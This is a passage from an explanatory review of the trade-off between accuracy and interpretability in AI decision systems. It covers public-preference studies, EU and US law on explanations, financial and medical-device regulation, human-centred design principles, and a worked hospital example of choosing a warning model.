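| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons for this pattern had more to do with what a person could do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant could use it to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. A patient who gets a kidney has less use for one. As one juror put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias. In recruitment, they saw less need for accuracy, since there may be no single best person for a job. High stakes cannot explain the pattern, because a decision about an offender is also very serious.

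Thirty-six people are a small sample, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the partial explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke patients, but in the other cases they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. A rejected job applicant or a former prisoner might have made a stronger case for explanations, or for accuracy.

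The organisers also told the jurors that a more explainable system would be less accurate. This is often false in criminal justice, where Angelino and colleagues' short rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A court that can have both accuracy and explainability does not need to know which the public prefers. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models sometimes match complex ones, and conclude that policymakers should set different rules for AI decisions in different fields.

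### Doctors and bankers

Doctors seem to want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the choice did not involve giving up any accuracy. The difference may still be real, because patients already rely on doctors' judgements that they cannot fully follow, while a doctor who acts on a model's advice may have to justify the decision afterwards.

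According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), the research company FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026 and found that 63% would consider a less transparent model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that they would be "willing to use" a model with little or no transparency. This is a stronger claim, because an executive who would consider such a model might still reject it.

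The question left the size of the gain open, so some executives may have imagined a slightly better model and others a far better one. It also combined accuracy with profit. When the jurors chose accuracy in medicine, they expected patients to benefit. But a lending model can increase a bank's returns without judging applicants more accurately, for instance by identifying people who will accept a higher interest rate. The two results therefore do not show that bankers and the public agree.

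The sponsors were Microsoft and SAS, which sells data and AI software, including products for governing AI. SAS (2026) presents the original report, *Why AI at Scale Needs Governance at Speed*, as evidence that banks' controls have fallen behind their use of AI. In October 2026, SAS announced that one of its AI governance products was available on Microsoft's online marketplace, so both companies could gain if banks decide that their controls are inadequate. This is a reason to be careful with the survey's figures on governance, such as the finding that only 18% of banks have fully working controls for their AI models, but less of a reason to doubt the 63% figure.

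### What stated preferences leave out

People do not always act on the preferences they state. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who found a joke-recommending AI system opaque avoided its recommendations, even though they knew it did better than humans. If patients or loan officers behaved the same way, they would lose some of an opaque model's extra accuracy by avoiding its advice, even though they might have chosen accuracy in a survey.

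Survey participants also judge a system before it has made a decision about them. Nussberger and colleagues did not specify whether the participant got the vaccine or the job. People who imagine they have a fair chance of success may want the most accurate system, but after being refused a loan, they may care more about finding out whether the lender used the wrong income.

People also cannot weigh a danger that nobody has noticed. A patient asked to choose between the pneumonia models would have seen two accuracy scores, and neither would have shown that the model treated asthma as protective. Nussberger and colleagues use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use without understanding them. They point out that their participants were most willing to accept such answers where unexpected consequences would do the most damage.

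Even if a large majority of people preferred accuracy to explanations, that would not settle what explanation a lender owes an applicant it rejects. Laws on explanations give rights to individuals, who can use them even if most people in the same position would not.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such decisions, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that lawmakers had removed the right from the binding articles.

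The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment to her.

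Dun & Bradstreet replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found this information inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, refused because it thought the company had done enough. She challenged the refusal, and the Viennese court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

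The judges found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. But the company cannot refuse to explain just because its calculation is complicated.

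Officials sometimes use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written by hand.

The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which a lender can do even with an opaque model. In the earlier example, an additive model gave an applicant a 33% risk of default, or 13% without her two late payments. If the lender's limit is 20%, it can truthfully tell her that she would have qualified without the late payments. A lender with a tree ensemble can make the same kind of statement after running the model on the changed record. The ruling therefore does not oblige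 lenders to use interpretable models.

The law puts pressure on lenders to give faithful explanations. A lender that fits a small decision tree to its ensemble and quotes reasons from the tree would not be describing the procedure it actually used. Explaining how changes to an applicant's data would alter the ensemble's decision avoids this problem, but a lender that changes one fact at a time could miss that the applicant must fix two problems together.

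An applicant usually can't tell whether the explanation is true. The Viennese court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about the woman, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to these. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In the EU, the owner of a secret score like COMPAS could therefore keep its formula from competitors, but not from the authorities.

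The right to an explanation may not apply when a person makes the final decision. A lender might try to avoid it by having an officer approve every refusal. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right still does not apply if an officer really weighs the score against other evidence. The public does not seem to make this distinction, since Nussberger and colleagues' participants wanted explanations about equally for advice and for decisions.

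### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly closes this gap. It sets duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices. Three of its articles concern interpretability:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
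- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own overreliance, override its output and stop it.
- Article 86 lets a person who has suffered from a significant decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 also applies when a loan officer made the decision with a model's help, so it covers cases that the GDPR does not. It is limited to listed uses, including credit, recruitment and law enforcement but not ordinary medical diagnosis. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry made a similar distinction.

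Article 13 of the EU AI Act is unclear about how much interpretability it requires. On a looser reading, a bank can interpret a score of 0.8 if it knows that 80% of applicants with that score repay, even if nobody there understands how the model produced it. On a stricter reading, the bank would also need to know which facts produced the score. Article 14 depends on people noticing a model's errors, and explanations have not reliably helped them do so in experiments.

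Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An applicant who wants an explanation in 2026 has a firmer basis in the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of an AI decision, but it has long had a strong rule for credit. Van der Veer and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. Under the regulation that implements it, lenders must give the principal reasons and may not simply reply that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

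The rule applies whether a person or a computer refused the loan, so the applicant does not have to show that the lender used AI. A lender with an additive model can read the reasons from the model's curves. In the earlier example, the late payments raised the applicant's risk more than the debt ratio did, so the lender lists them first. A lender with a tree ensemble must use a method such as SHAP or LIME, and the order of the reasons may depend on which method it picks.

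In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, advised that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. This advice has less legal force than the regulation it interprets, and the bureau can withdraw it without removing the lender's duty. A lender that switches to an opaque model would therefore still need to give accurate reasons.

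An applicant learns less under the American duty than under the European one. A reason such as "too many late payments" may be specific and correct, but it leaves out how many would have been acceptable. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the decision, which would be more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

### How financial supervisors treat the trade-off

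Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, the authorities that check whether they are financially sound. Supervisors want a bank to understand its own models because a faulty one could cause large losses. When international regulators first allowed banks to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, they warned that a "black box" the bank's own staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence.

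Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules on model risk in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The paper gives their own views, not the bank's. They distinguish explainability (why a model produced an output) from interpretability (how it works inside). Only a few national authorities had detailed guidelines on models, and most of these guidelines did not mention explainability. These authorities nonetheless expected senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it, and independent staff to check that its design made sense.

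It is hard to see how a bank could do this with a large language model. Under the guidelines, riskier models should also get more checks, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

The problem is worse when a bank buys its model from another company. In a 2024 British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside. For such models, the 2011 US guidelines that the paper reviewed allowed banks to rely more on testing how a model's outputs change with its inputs and on comparing the model with others. Japan's guidelines accepted checks that used the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was the strictest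 and treated a purchased model as unfit for use if the bank did not fully understand it.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to recognise the trade-off openly. A first step would be to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one under various conditions. They also cite a Canadian report which notes that complex models are not always more accurate.

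A bolder step would be a waiver that lets a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. A gain of one percentage point on a small test set would not be enough. In return, the bank would have to test whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, keep people in charge of it and be ready to shut it down quickly.

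Many banks could not meet these conditions today, if the FT Longitude survey is right. EconoTimes reports that 42% of the executives said their banks had no "kill switch" for a model that exceeds its limits, and only 19% said their banks monitored models for drift in real time. So some of the 63% who would consider a less transparent model probably work at banks without the safeguards a waiver would require.

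Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank benefits when such a model underestimates risk. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loan, or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor is a minimum share of the capital that a standard formula would require:

required capital = the larger of (model's figure) and (floor × standard figure)

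Suppose a bank's capital requirement is €100 million under the standard formula and €60 million under an opaque model. Current international rules set a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must hold €72.5 million. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise this to €85 million. The bank could still use the model but would save less capital, whether the model was right or wrong. Unlike the other rules, this would put a price on the lack of interpretability.

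### Medical devices

Medical-device regulators put more emphasis on testing, as Alex London would. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten principles for devices that use machine learning. None of the principles requires a model whose computation a doctor can follow. Where a person works with the model, the regulators ask developers to consider whether people can interpret its outputs, and to focus on how well the person and the model perform together, which is the joint accuracy that experiments with doctors measure. They also want users to get clear information about the device's intended use, known limitations and performance in different groups of patients.

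Interpretability affects which programs count as medical devices. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so AsymMirai could not qualify however clear its boxes were. A program that applied CHADS₂ to a patient's records probably could. Developers of this kind of software can therefore choose between a model that doctors can check for themselves and one that is regulated as a device.

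### Whether an opaque model can comply

Hardly any of these rules require an intrinsically interpretable model. The Emirati rule on purchased models comes closest, and it could exclude most language models. The GDPR and the American credit rule require adequate explanations for the person affected, and the AI Act will also require human oversight. Financial supervisors mainly ask whether the bank's own staff understand the model, and medical-device regulators ask how well it works when its users operate it. A lender can therefore legally keep an opaque model as long as the reasons it gives for its decisions are true.

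That condition may be expensive to meet. The lender has to choose an explanation method, test it against the model and defend it if an applicant complains. With a scoring rule or an additive model, the lender can take the reasons directly from the calculation. On loan data, where the gap in accuracy is often about one percentage point, the extra work could cost more than the opaque model's added accuracy earns.

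A language model makes this duty even harder to meet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that such a model picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change even when the input does not. Suppose a lender reruns a rejected application with the debt ratio lowered to below 35%, the model approves it once, and the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with that ratio. If the model also approves her original application in three runs out of ten, that approval may have been luck. The lender would have to run both versions many times, or remove the randomness, before it could say what difference her debts had made. It could not safely quote the model's written reasoning instead, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

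## Human-centred design principles and what they rest on

The law mostly lets a lender or hospital keep an opaque model, so someone other than lawmakers has to decide what people should be able to understand about it. Advocates of human-centred design would start with the people who use the model and the people it affects. In this section, performance means accuracy, except in a hospital example, where it means the share of deteriorating patients that a model finds.

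### From the trade-off to human-centred design

One argument for human-centred design starts from the trade-off between performance and interpretability:

1. Making all of a high-performing model understandable costs accuracy, computing power or fidelity.
2. Explanations added after training avoid some of that cost but can mislead people.
3. Designers therefore cannot make everything understandable to everyone and have to choose.
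4. What people need to understand depends on what they have to do.
5. Designers should therefore begin by deciding who needs to understand what, and for which action.

The first premise is often false for tables of records, where a readable model may be about as accurate as an opaque one, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose a hospital had a perfectly readable model that was as accurate as any other, with a curve for each of 74 features. A nurse with two minutes per patient could not study 74 curves. Liao and Varshney point out that people may find a completely transparent model incomprehensible or overwhelming. Even when interpretability does not reduce accuracy, people have limited time and attention, so someone would still have to choose what to show them.

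The trade-off makes a wrong choice harder to correct. If the readable model's display showed nurses the wrong facts, the hospital could change the display the following week, but if the hospital had bought an opaque model, or one trained around a fixed list of concepts, it might have to replace the whole model.

The argument concludes that designers must choose, but it doesn't establish that users should take part in the choice, as human-centred design holds. That also requires the premise that designers are bad at guessing what users need.

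### Finding out what users need

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2025) offers some evidence for that premise. It describes a Norwegian hospital project whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team first tried to explain which patterns the model had found, but its methods did not satisfy the clinicians. Over the next 18 months, the developers showed three clinicians the predictions for nine infants and revised the software after each infant. A simple graph of the prediction worked well because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment.

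"Work well" here means that the clinicians trusted the system. The study could not establish whether the graph helped them notice wrong predictions. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would typically include only one case. To protect the infants, the team also showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

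Liao and Varshney describe a way to find out what users need before building anything. In earlier research, Liao and others interviewed 20 designers who worked on 16 applications of machine learning and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, which fall into nine categories. Six concern the model's behaviour: how it works overall, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what would change the output, what would leave the output the same, and what would happen if a particular input changed. The other three concern its performance, its training data and what people can do with its output, and a developer can answer those questions without explaining the model's computation.

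The designer asks users which of these questions matter to them, then picks a method that answers them. SHAP, for example, addresses "why", but a rejected applicant who wants to know how to get a different result needs to be told which changes would be enough to get one. The questions that matter to a person may also change over time. A doctor may want an overview of the model during training and, later, the reasons for one patient's score.

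The interviews are evidence of what users ask, although designers reported the questions on their behalf, but not evidence that answering those questions improves decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explaining why a model preferred an answer often just made people more likely to accept it. Sporsem and colleagues cite a review of 30 practices for working out what explanations users need, which found that most proposed solutions had not been tried in real projects.

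In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply human-centred design to language models. They want developers to consider people's needs at every stage, from collecting data to maintaining the finished system, and not only in the last stage of training. They adopt four general principles: focus on real people, solve the core problem, treat everything as part of a connected system, and improve the design through repeated prototypes. They support these principles by argument.

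The approach is harder to apply to a language model than to a single-purpose model, because the developer cannot know all its users. Ziems and colleagues also include people who never use the model. For example, a language model that a doctor uses to write clinical notes can affect patients, their families and insurers. To decide whose needs come first, they suggest considering who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design, though they offer no formula. A hospital could involve such people in choosing the tasks, the display and the tests, but it usually has no influence over pre-training.

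### Four principles of explainable AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to describe what a good explanation requires in any field. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation.
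- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST developed its principles through a public workshop and public comments, so they reflect expert opinion rather than experimental results. The requirement to supply an explanation is supported only by argument. It sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it by giving a false reason. NIST also accepts that some systems may not need explanations.

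The other principles have some support. Bell and colleagues' participants found readable models confusing, which is a reason to check that an explanation is meaningful to its audience. The case for explanation accuracy is stronger, because an inaccurate explanation can mislead people. In the loan test, for example, a language model described debt as a negative factor, although more debt sometimes raised its estimate of repayment.

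These two principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most people, while a short one may be clear but leave out much of what the system did. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the required level of detail to vary, comparing this to a neuroscientist who describes a finding in full to a colleague and more simply to friends. This seems reasonable as long as the simplification only leaves things out. For example, showing a nurse only the three largest of 20 contributions to a risk score is incomplete, but showing contributions from a different model may be wrong.

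The evidence for the knowledge-limits principle is indirect. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned people that an apartment was unusual, seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistake. But a system can warn only about limits it can detect. A check for unfamiliar cases or low confidence would probably not have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models, because their training records included many patients with asthma.

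### The five needs and InterpretCC

*The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) lists five needs for systems whose predictions people use directly to make decisions. There is often better evidence that a method fails to meet a need than that meeting it would help anyone.

| Need | What the explanation must do | Evidence that it matters |
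|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Arrive within seconds | Argument alone |
| Accurate | Reflect the network's actual process, or state a level of confidence | Cases in which unfaithful explanations misled people or could have done so |
| Actionable | Help someone take a suitable action | Stated preferences of teachers |
| Human-interpretable | Make sense to people outside computer science | Studies of preferred formats, and experiments in which detail confused people |
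| Consistent | Stay similar for similar cases | Argument alone |

"Accurate" refers to the explanation, so the accuracy of the prediction is not on the list. How quickly people need an explanation depends on the use. A nurse needs a reason immediately, but someone contesting last month's loan decision can wait.

Consistency can conflict with accuracy. In the home-equity model, two applicants with external risk estimates of 63 and 65 are nearly alike but fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so a faithful explanation has to reflect the difference.

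The three researchers argue that post-hoc methods fail most of these needs. These methods often take tens of minutes, usually give no measure of their own reliability, and can give very different results when only the random seed changes. Experts can't reliably check the explanations, since they tend to prefer ones that fit what they already believe. The three researchers want neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to traditional simple models, which Rudin recommends.

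Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, built such a network in two versions. In the version called feature gating, one part of the network looks at all the facts about a case and selects a few, and another part makes the prediction from those alone. In group routing, people first sort the facts into meaningful groups. Each group has its own small network, or expert, and the output is

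output = Σ gᵢ × (prediction of expert i)

where gᵢ is the weight of group i. If the weight is zero, the model ignores that expert.

In an invented example, a model predicts whether a student will fail an online course. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the expert that uses facts about effort, 0.3 to the expert that uses facts about regular study, and zero to all others. If these two experts predict risks of 80% and 40%, the output is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. A teacher can see which kinds of facts the experts used, but not how each expert calculated its prediction.

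Swamy and colleagues tested the designs on four online courses, a breast-cancer data set, two text tasks and an artificial data set. The table compares the designs with an ordinary neural network and with NAM, which uses small neural networks to learn the curves of an additive model. Scores for the courses are balanced accuracy across passing and failing students, and the other scores are plain accuracy.

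| Data set | Ordinary network | NAM | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course DSP | 82.8% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course Geo | 73.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Course HWTS | 73.9% | 73.1% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course VA | 74.9% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | – | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | 91.1% | – | 88.2% | 91.8% |
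| Artificial data | 86.7% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

They conclude that InterpretCC does not compromise on performance, although feature gating did significantly worse on the breast cancer task. They treat most of the other results as comparable because the confidence intervals overlap, but those intervals are wide because each result comes from only three training runs. On the news task, feature gating would misclassify about 126 more articles in every 3,000 than the ordinary network.

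The group-routing column is also somewhat inflated, because it shows the best of three ways of grouping the facts for each course. These best scores average 79.2%, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network. With the same grouping method for all four courses, the average is 75.1%, 77.1% or 78.0%, depending on the method. The breast-cancer test set had only about 57 patients, so group routing's lead there is about three patients. The comparison also leaves out tree ensembles, which are often the strongest opaque models for tabular data.

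Swamy and colleagues go too far when they say their models support statements that a case got its prediction "because and only because" it belonged to certain categories. The part of the network that chooses the facts takes all of them as input, so a fact that the experts don't use can still affect which experts the model uses. A student's nationality, for example, could influence the prediction by changing the weights, even if no expert with a positive weight used it. This resembles the leakage that affects concept bottlenecks.

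The name of a group can also be a poor guide to the words in it. For the news task, the researchers sorted words by library subject categories. The category "language" was active far more often than most others, and they suspect that it collected words that did not fit anywhere else. Telling a reader that an article belongs under business partly because of its "language" words would not help much.

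The researchers then showed 56 teachers the predictions for four students, with explanations from four kinds of model. On a scale from 1 to 5, feature gating had the best overall rating (3.78), followed by group routing (3.41), a network that learns its own concepts (3.38) and NAM (3.20). Teachers considered completeness and brevity less important than usefulness, help in judging whether to trust the model, and help in giving feedback to students. The study measured preferences and did not test whether teachers made better decisions. The researchers had to rewrite the rival models' explanations heavily for non-technical readers, which may have affected the ratings.

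Swamy and colleagues explicitly put useful explanations ahead of performance, which is a value judgement. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry might have agreed with it for criminal justice, but most of them rejected it for diagnosing strokes.

### Evidence for and against each option

All these proposals assume that a model gives an answer and then explains it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this arrangement is the problem, because people fixate on the answer. He wants decision tools to be less like Bluster, a friend who always tells you what to do and why, and more like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and then gives you the evidence for and against it.

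In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three, then lets the doctor examine each one and decide. For basal-cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists bleeding and scarring as evidence in favour, and itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images, including images of skin cancer.

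Miller's case relies partly on research into how experts think. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. He admits that users may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort than accepting a recommendation.

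Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. They measured the weight of evidence that a fact x gives to a hypothesis h:

weight = log( P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) )

If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace but only 20% of other houses do, a fireplace has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

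One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, without a recommendation. The model was wrong about half the 12 houses. People who saw a recommendation agreed with 74% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 53% in the group without one. But the second group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right (24% of the time, against 18%). Overall, the second group's judgements were slightly better on a measure that accounts for people's confidence, and the group took no longer.

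The benefit depends on the model's accuracy. Seeing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with correct ones by about 7. If people behaved the same way with other models, withholding the recommendation could raise the number of correct decisions only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because people who rejected a wrong price range did not always choose the right one. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a recommendation would probably lead to better decisions.

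The test also used a simple model that treats each fact as independent, so the weights were part of the model's computation. For an opaque model, a post-hoc method would have to estimate such weights, and the estimates could be unfaithful. Even faithful weights can mislead people. In the test, the evidence for one house favoured the wrong price range, and all the participants followed it.

### A hospital chooses a warning model

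If a hospital wanted a model to flag ward patients who are likely to deteriorate within a day, it would first list the people involved, the decisions they make and what they need to know.

| Person | Decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Whether to re-examine the patient now | Which measurements raised the risk, and whether any are missing |
| Doctor on call | Whether to start treatment or arrange intensive care | Evidence for and against the likely causes |
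| Team responsible for the model | Whether to release, repair or withdraw it | How it uses each feature, and its errors in each group of patients |
| Patient or relative | Whether to question the care | What part the model played, and which facts counted |

Miller's approach may suit the doctor, who makes fewer and harder decisions, but probably not a nurse handling 20 alerts. These are guesses until the hospital asks its staff and patients and watches them use a prototype.

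The hospital would next train an interpretable baseline, such as an additive model, on the same records as the opaque candidate. Someone who knows the wards should check what those records mean. If "deteriorated" means "went to intensive care", the model will learn which patients doctors chose to transfer, including any they transferred too late.

The measure of performance should reflect what staff can do. In a hypothetical test, 200 of 10,000 patients deteriorate, and nurses have time to re-examine the 500 with the highest scores. The additive model's top 500 include 120 of the patients who deteriorate, and the opaque model's include 130. Accuracy would be useless here, because a model that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98% of patients. The gap of ten patients is uncertain. If the opaque model alone found 20 of the patients and the additive model alone found ten others, the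 standard error of the gap is √30, about 5.5 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21.

The hospital then has to find out how staff use the alerts, because they may make more accurate decisions with the weaker model. If they act on 70% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 80% of the additive model's, the opaque model leads to help for 91 patients and the additive model for 96. Staff may not respond this way, and in the apartment experiment people followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one. The hospital could start by showing predictions only after staff have decided, as the Norwegian team did. It could then run simulations that include wrong alerts, followed by a randomised trial like the Swedish one in mammography.

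If the two models lead to similar results for patients, the additive model is the better choice, because the team can find and repair faults such as the asthma pattern. If the opaque model clearly helps more patients, the hospital could reasonably choose it after checking the results for smaller groups and making sure it can meet its legal duties. The hospital should decide before the trial how large a difference would justify choosing the opaque model.

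After release, the hospital has to monitor both the model and its users. If nurses accept every alert within a second, their review adds little. ICTjournal's interview with Christoph Heitz, a professor at the Swiss university ZHAW, makes this point in its title, *Un humain qui clique sur ‹confirmer› ne constitue pas encore un contrôle* ("A human who clicks 'confirm' is not yet a control", 2026).

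Successful alerts complicate the monitoring because a patient who gets treatment in time may never deteriorate, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records could learn that such patients are safe, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. The team therefore needs to record what staff did after each alert.

Documented failures support many of the procedure's steps, but the case for the whole procedure rests on argument. The failures do not show that following every step will make a hospital's patients healthier. The procedure also takes time and expertise that a small hospital may not have.

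### Winning trust and deserving it

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted at length in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (2026), objects that user-centred design can become a way of managing users. He accepts Rudin's reasoning that nobody can fully explain a black box, and says some specialists have responded by studying users' psychology so they can redesign black boxes to inspire trust. A redesign that inspires trust does not necessarily give users good reason to trust the system.

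The objection applies to some of the evidence for human-centred design. Sporsem and colleagues judged their graph largely by whether clinicians trusted the system, and the InterpretCC study relied on teachers' opinions. In the melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. A hospital that measured success by trust would have considered those explanations effective.

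Designers can answer the objection by testing whether people's reliance is appropriate. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which depends on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. A good design should make people less willing to follow a model when it is wrong, so a test has to include wrong outputs, as Le and colleagues' did. A design that raises trust equally whether the model is right or wrong has failed, even if people like it.

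Kayser-Bril would also like lawmakers to require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their heads. Such a law would work only if someone trained a serious interpretable baseline for comparison, but a company selling an opaque model has little reason to train one.

### Whether explainability research is ready

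Human-centred design also needs reliable methods of explanation, which may not exist yet. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have produced methods before agreeing on what the methods should achieve. In its survey of people who use explanation methods, 24% had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were, and 38% reported problems fitting explanations into people's work.

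Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that explainability research can let theory follow practice, as deep learning did. Progress in deep learning was clear because predictions kept getting better on shared benchmarks. Without such a sign of progress, more explainability methods may only add to the confusion. They propose that every paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use and evaluate the method with its intended users.

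Most of the principles above are unfinished by this standard. "Actionable" and "meaningful" have no agreed tests, and even a precise goal may not be enough to make an explanation useful. For example, a method can correctly identify the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan, but that change could be being ten years younger, which is impossible. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output, which conflicts with NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

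The hospital can test whether its nurses find more of the patients who are deteriorating with one display than with another, without waiting for researchers to agree. This is the kind of evaluation Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend. But the result may not hold in another hospital, and without common definitions, even many such tests may not produce general knowledge.

### Whether testing outcomes is enough

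If the hospital is going to run a trial anyway, explaining the model may seem unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing post-hoc explanations with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Verification requires no claims about how the system works inside, and a well-tested alarm may be enough for the nurse's purposes.

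Monitoring can reduce some limits of outcome testing, such as those seen in the medical cases. But the team also cannot use test results alone to work out how to repair a fault, or to explain to a rejected loan applicant which facts counted against her. Both tasks require some account of how the model reaches its outputs.

The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that every user needs an explanation, but human-centred design does not depend on that idea. If a nurse needs only a reliable alarm, a designer who starts from her needs will give her one and put the effort into testing it. Afroogh and colleagues themselves want systems that suit particular groups of users, as well as verification and better technical analysis of models.
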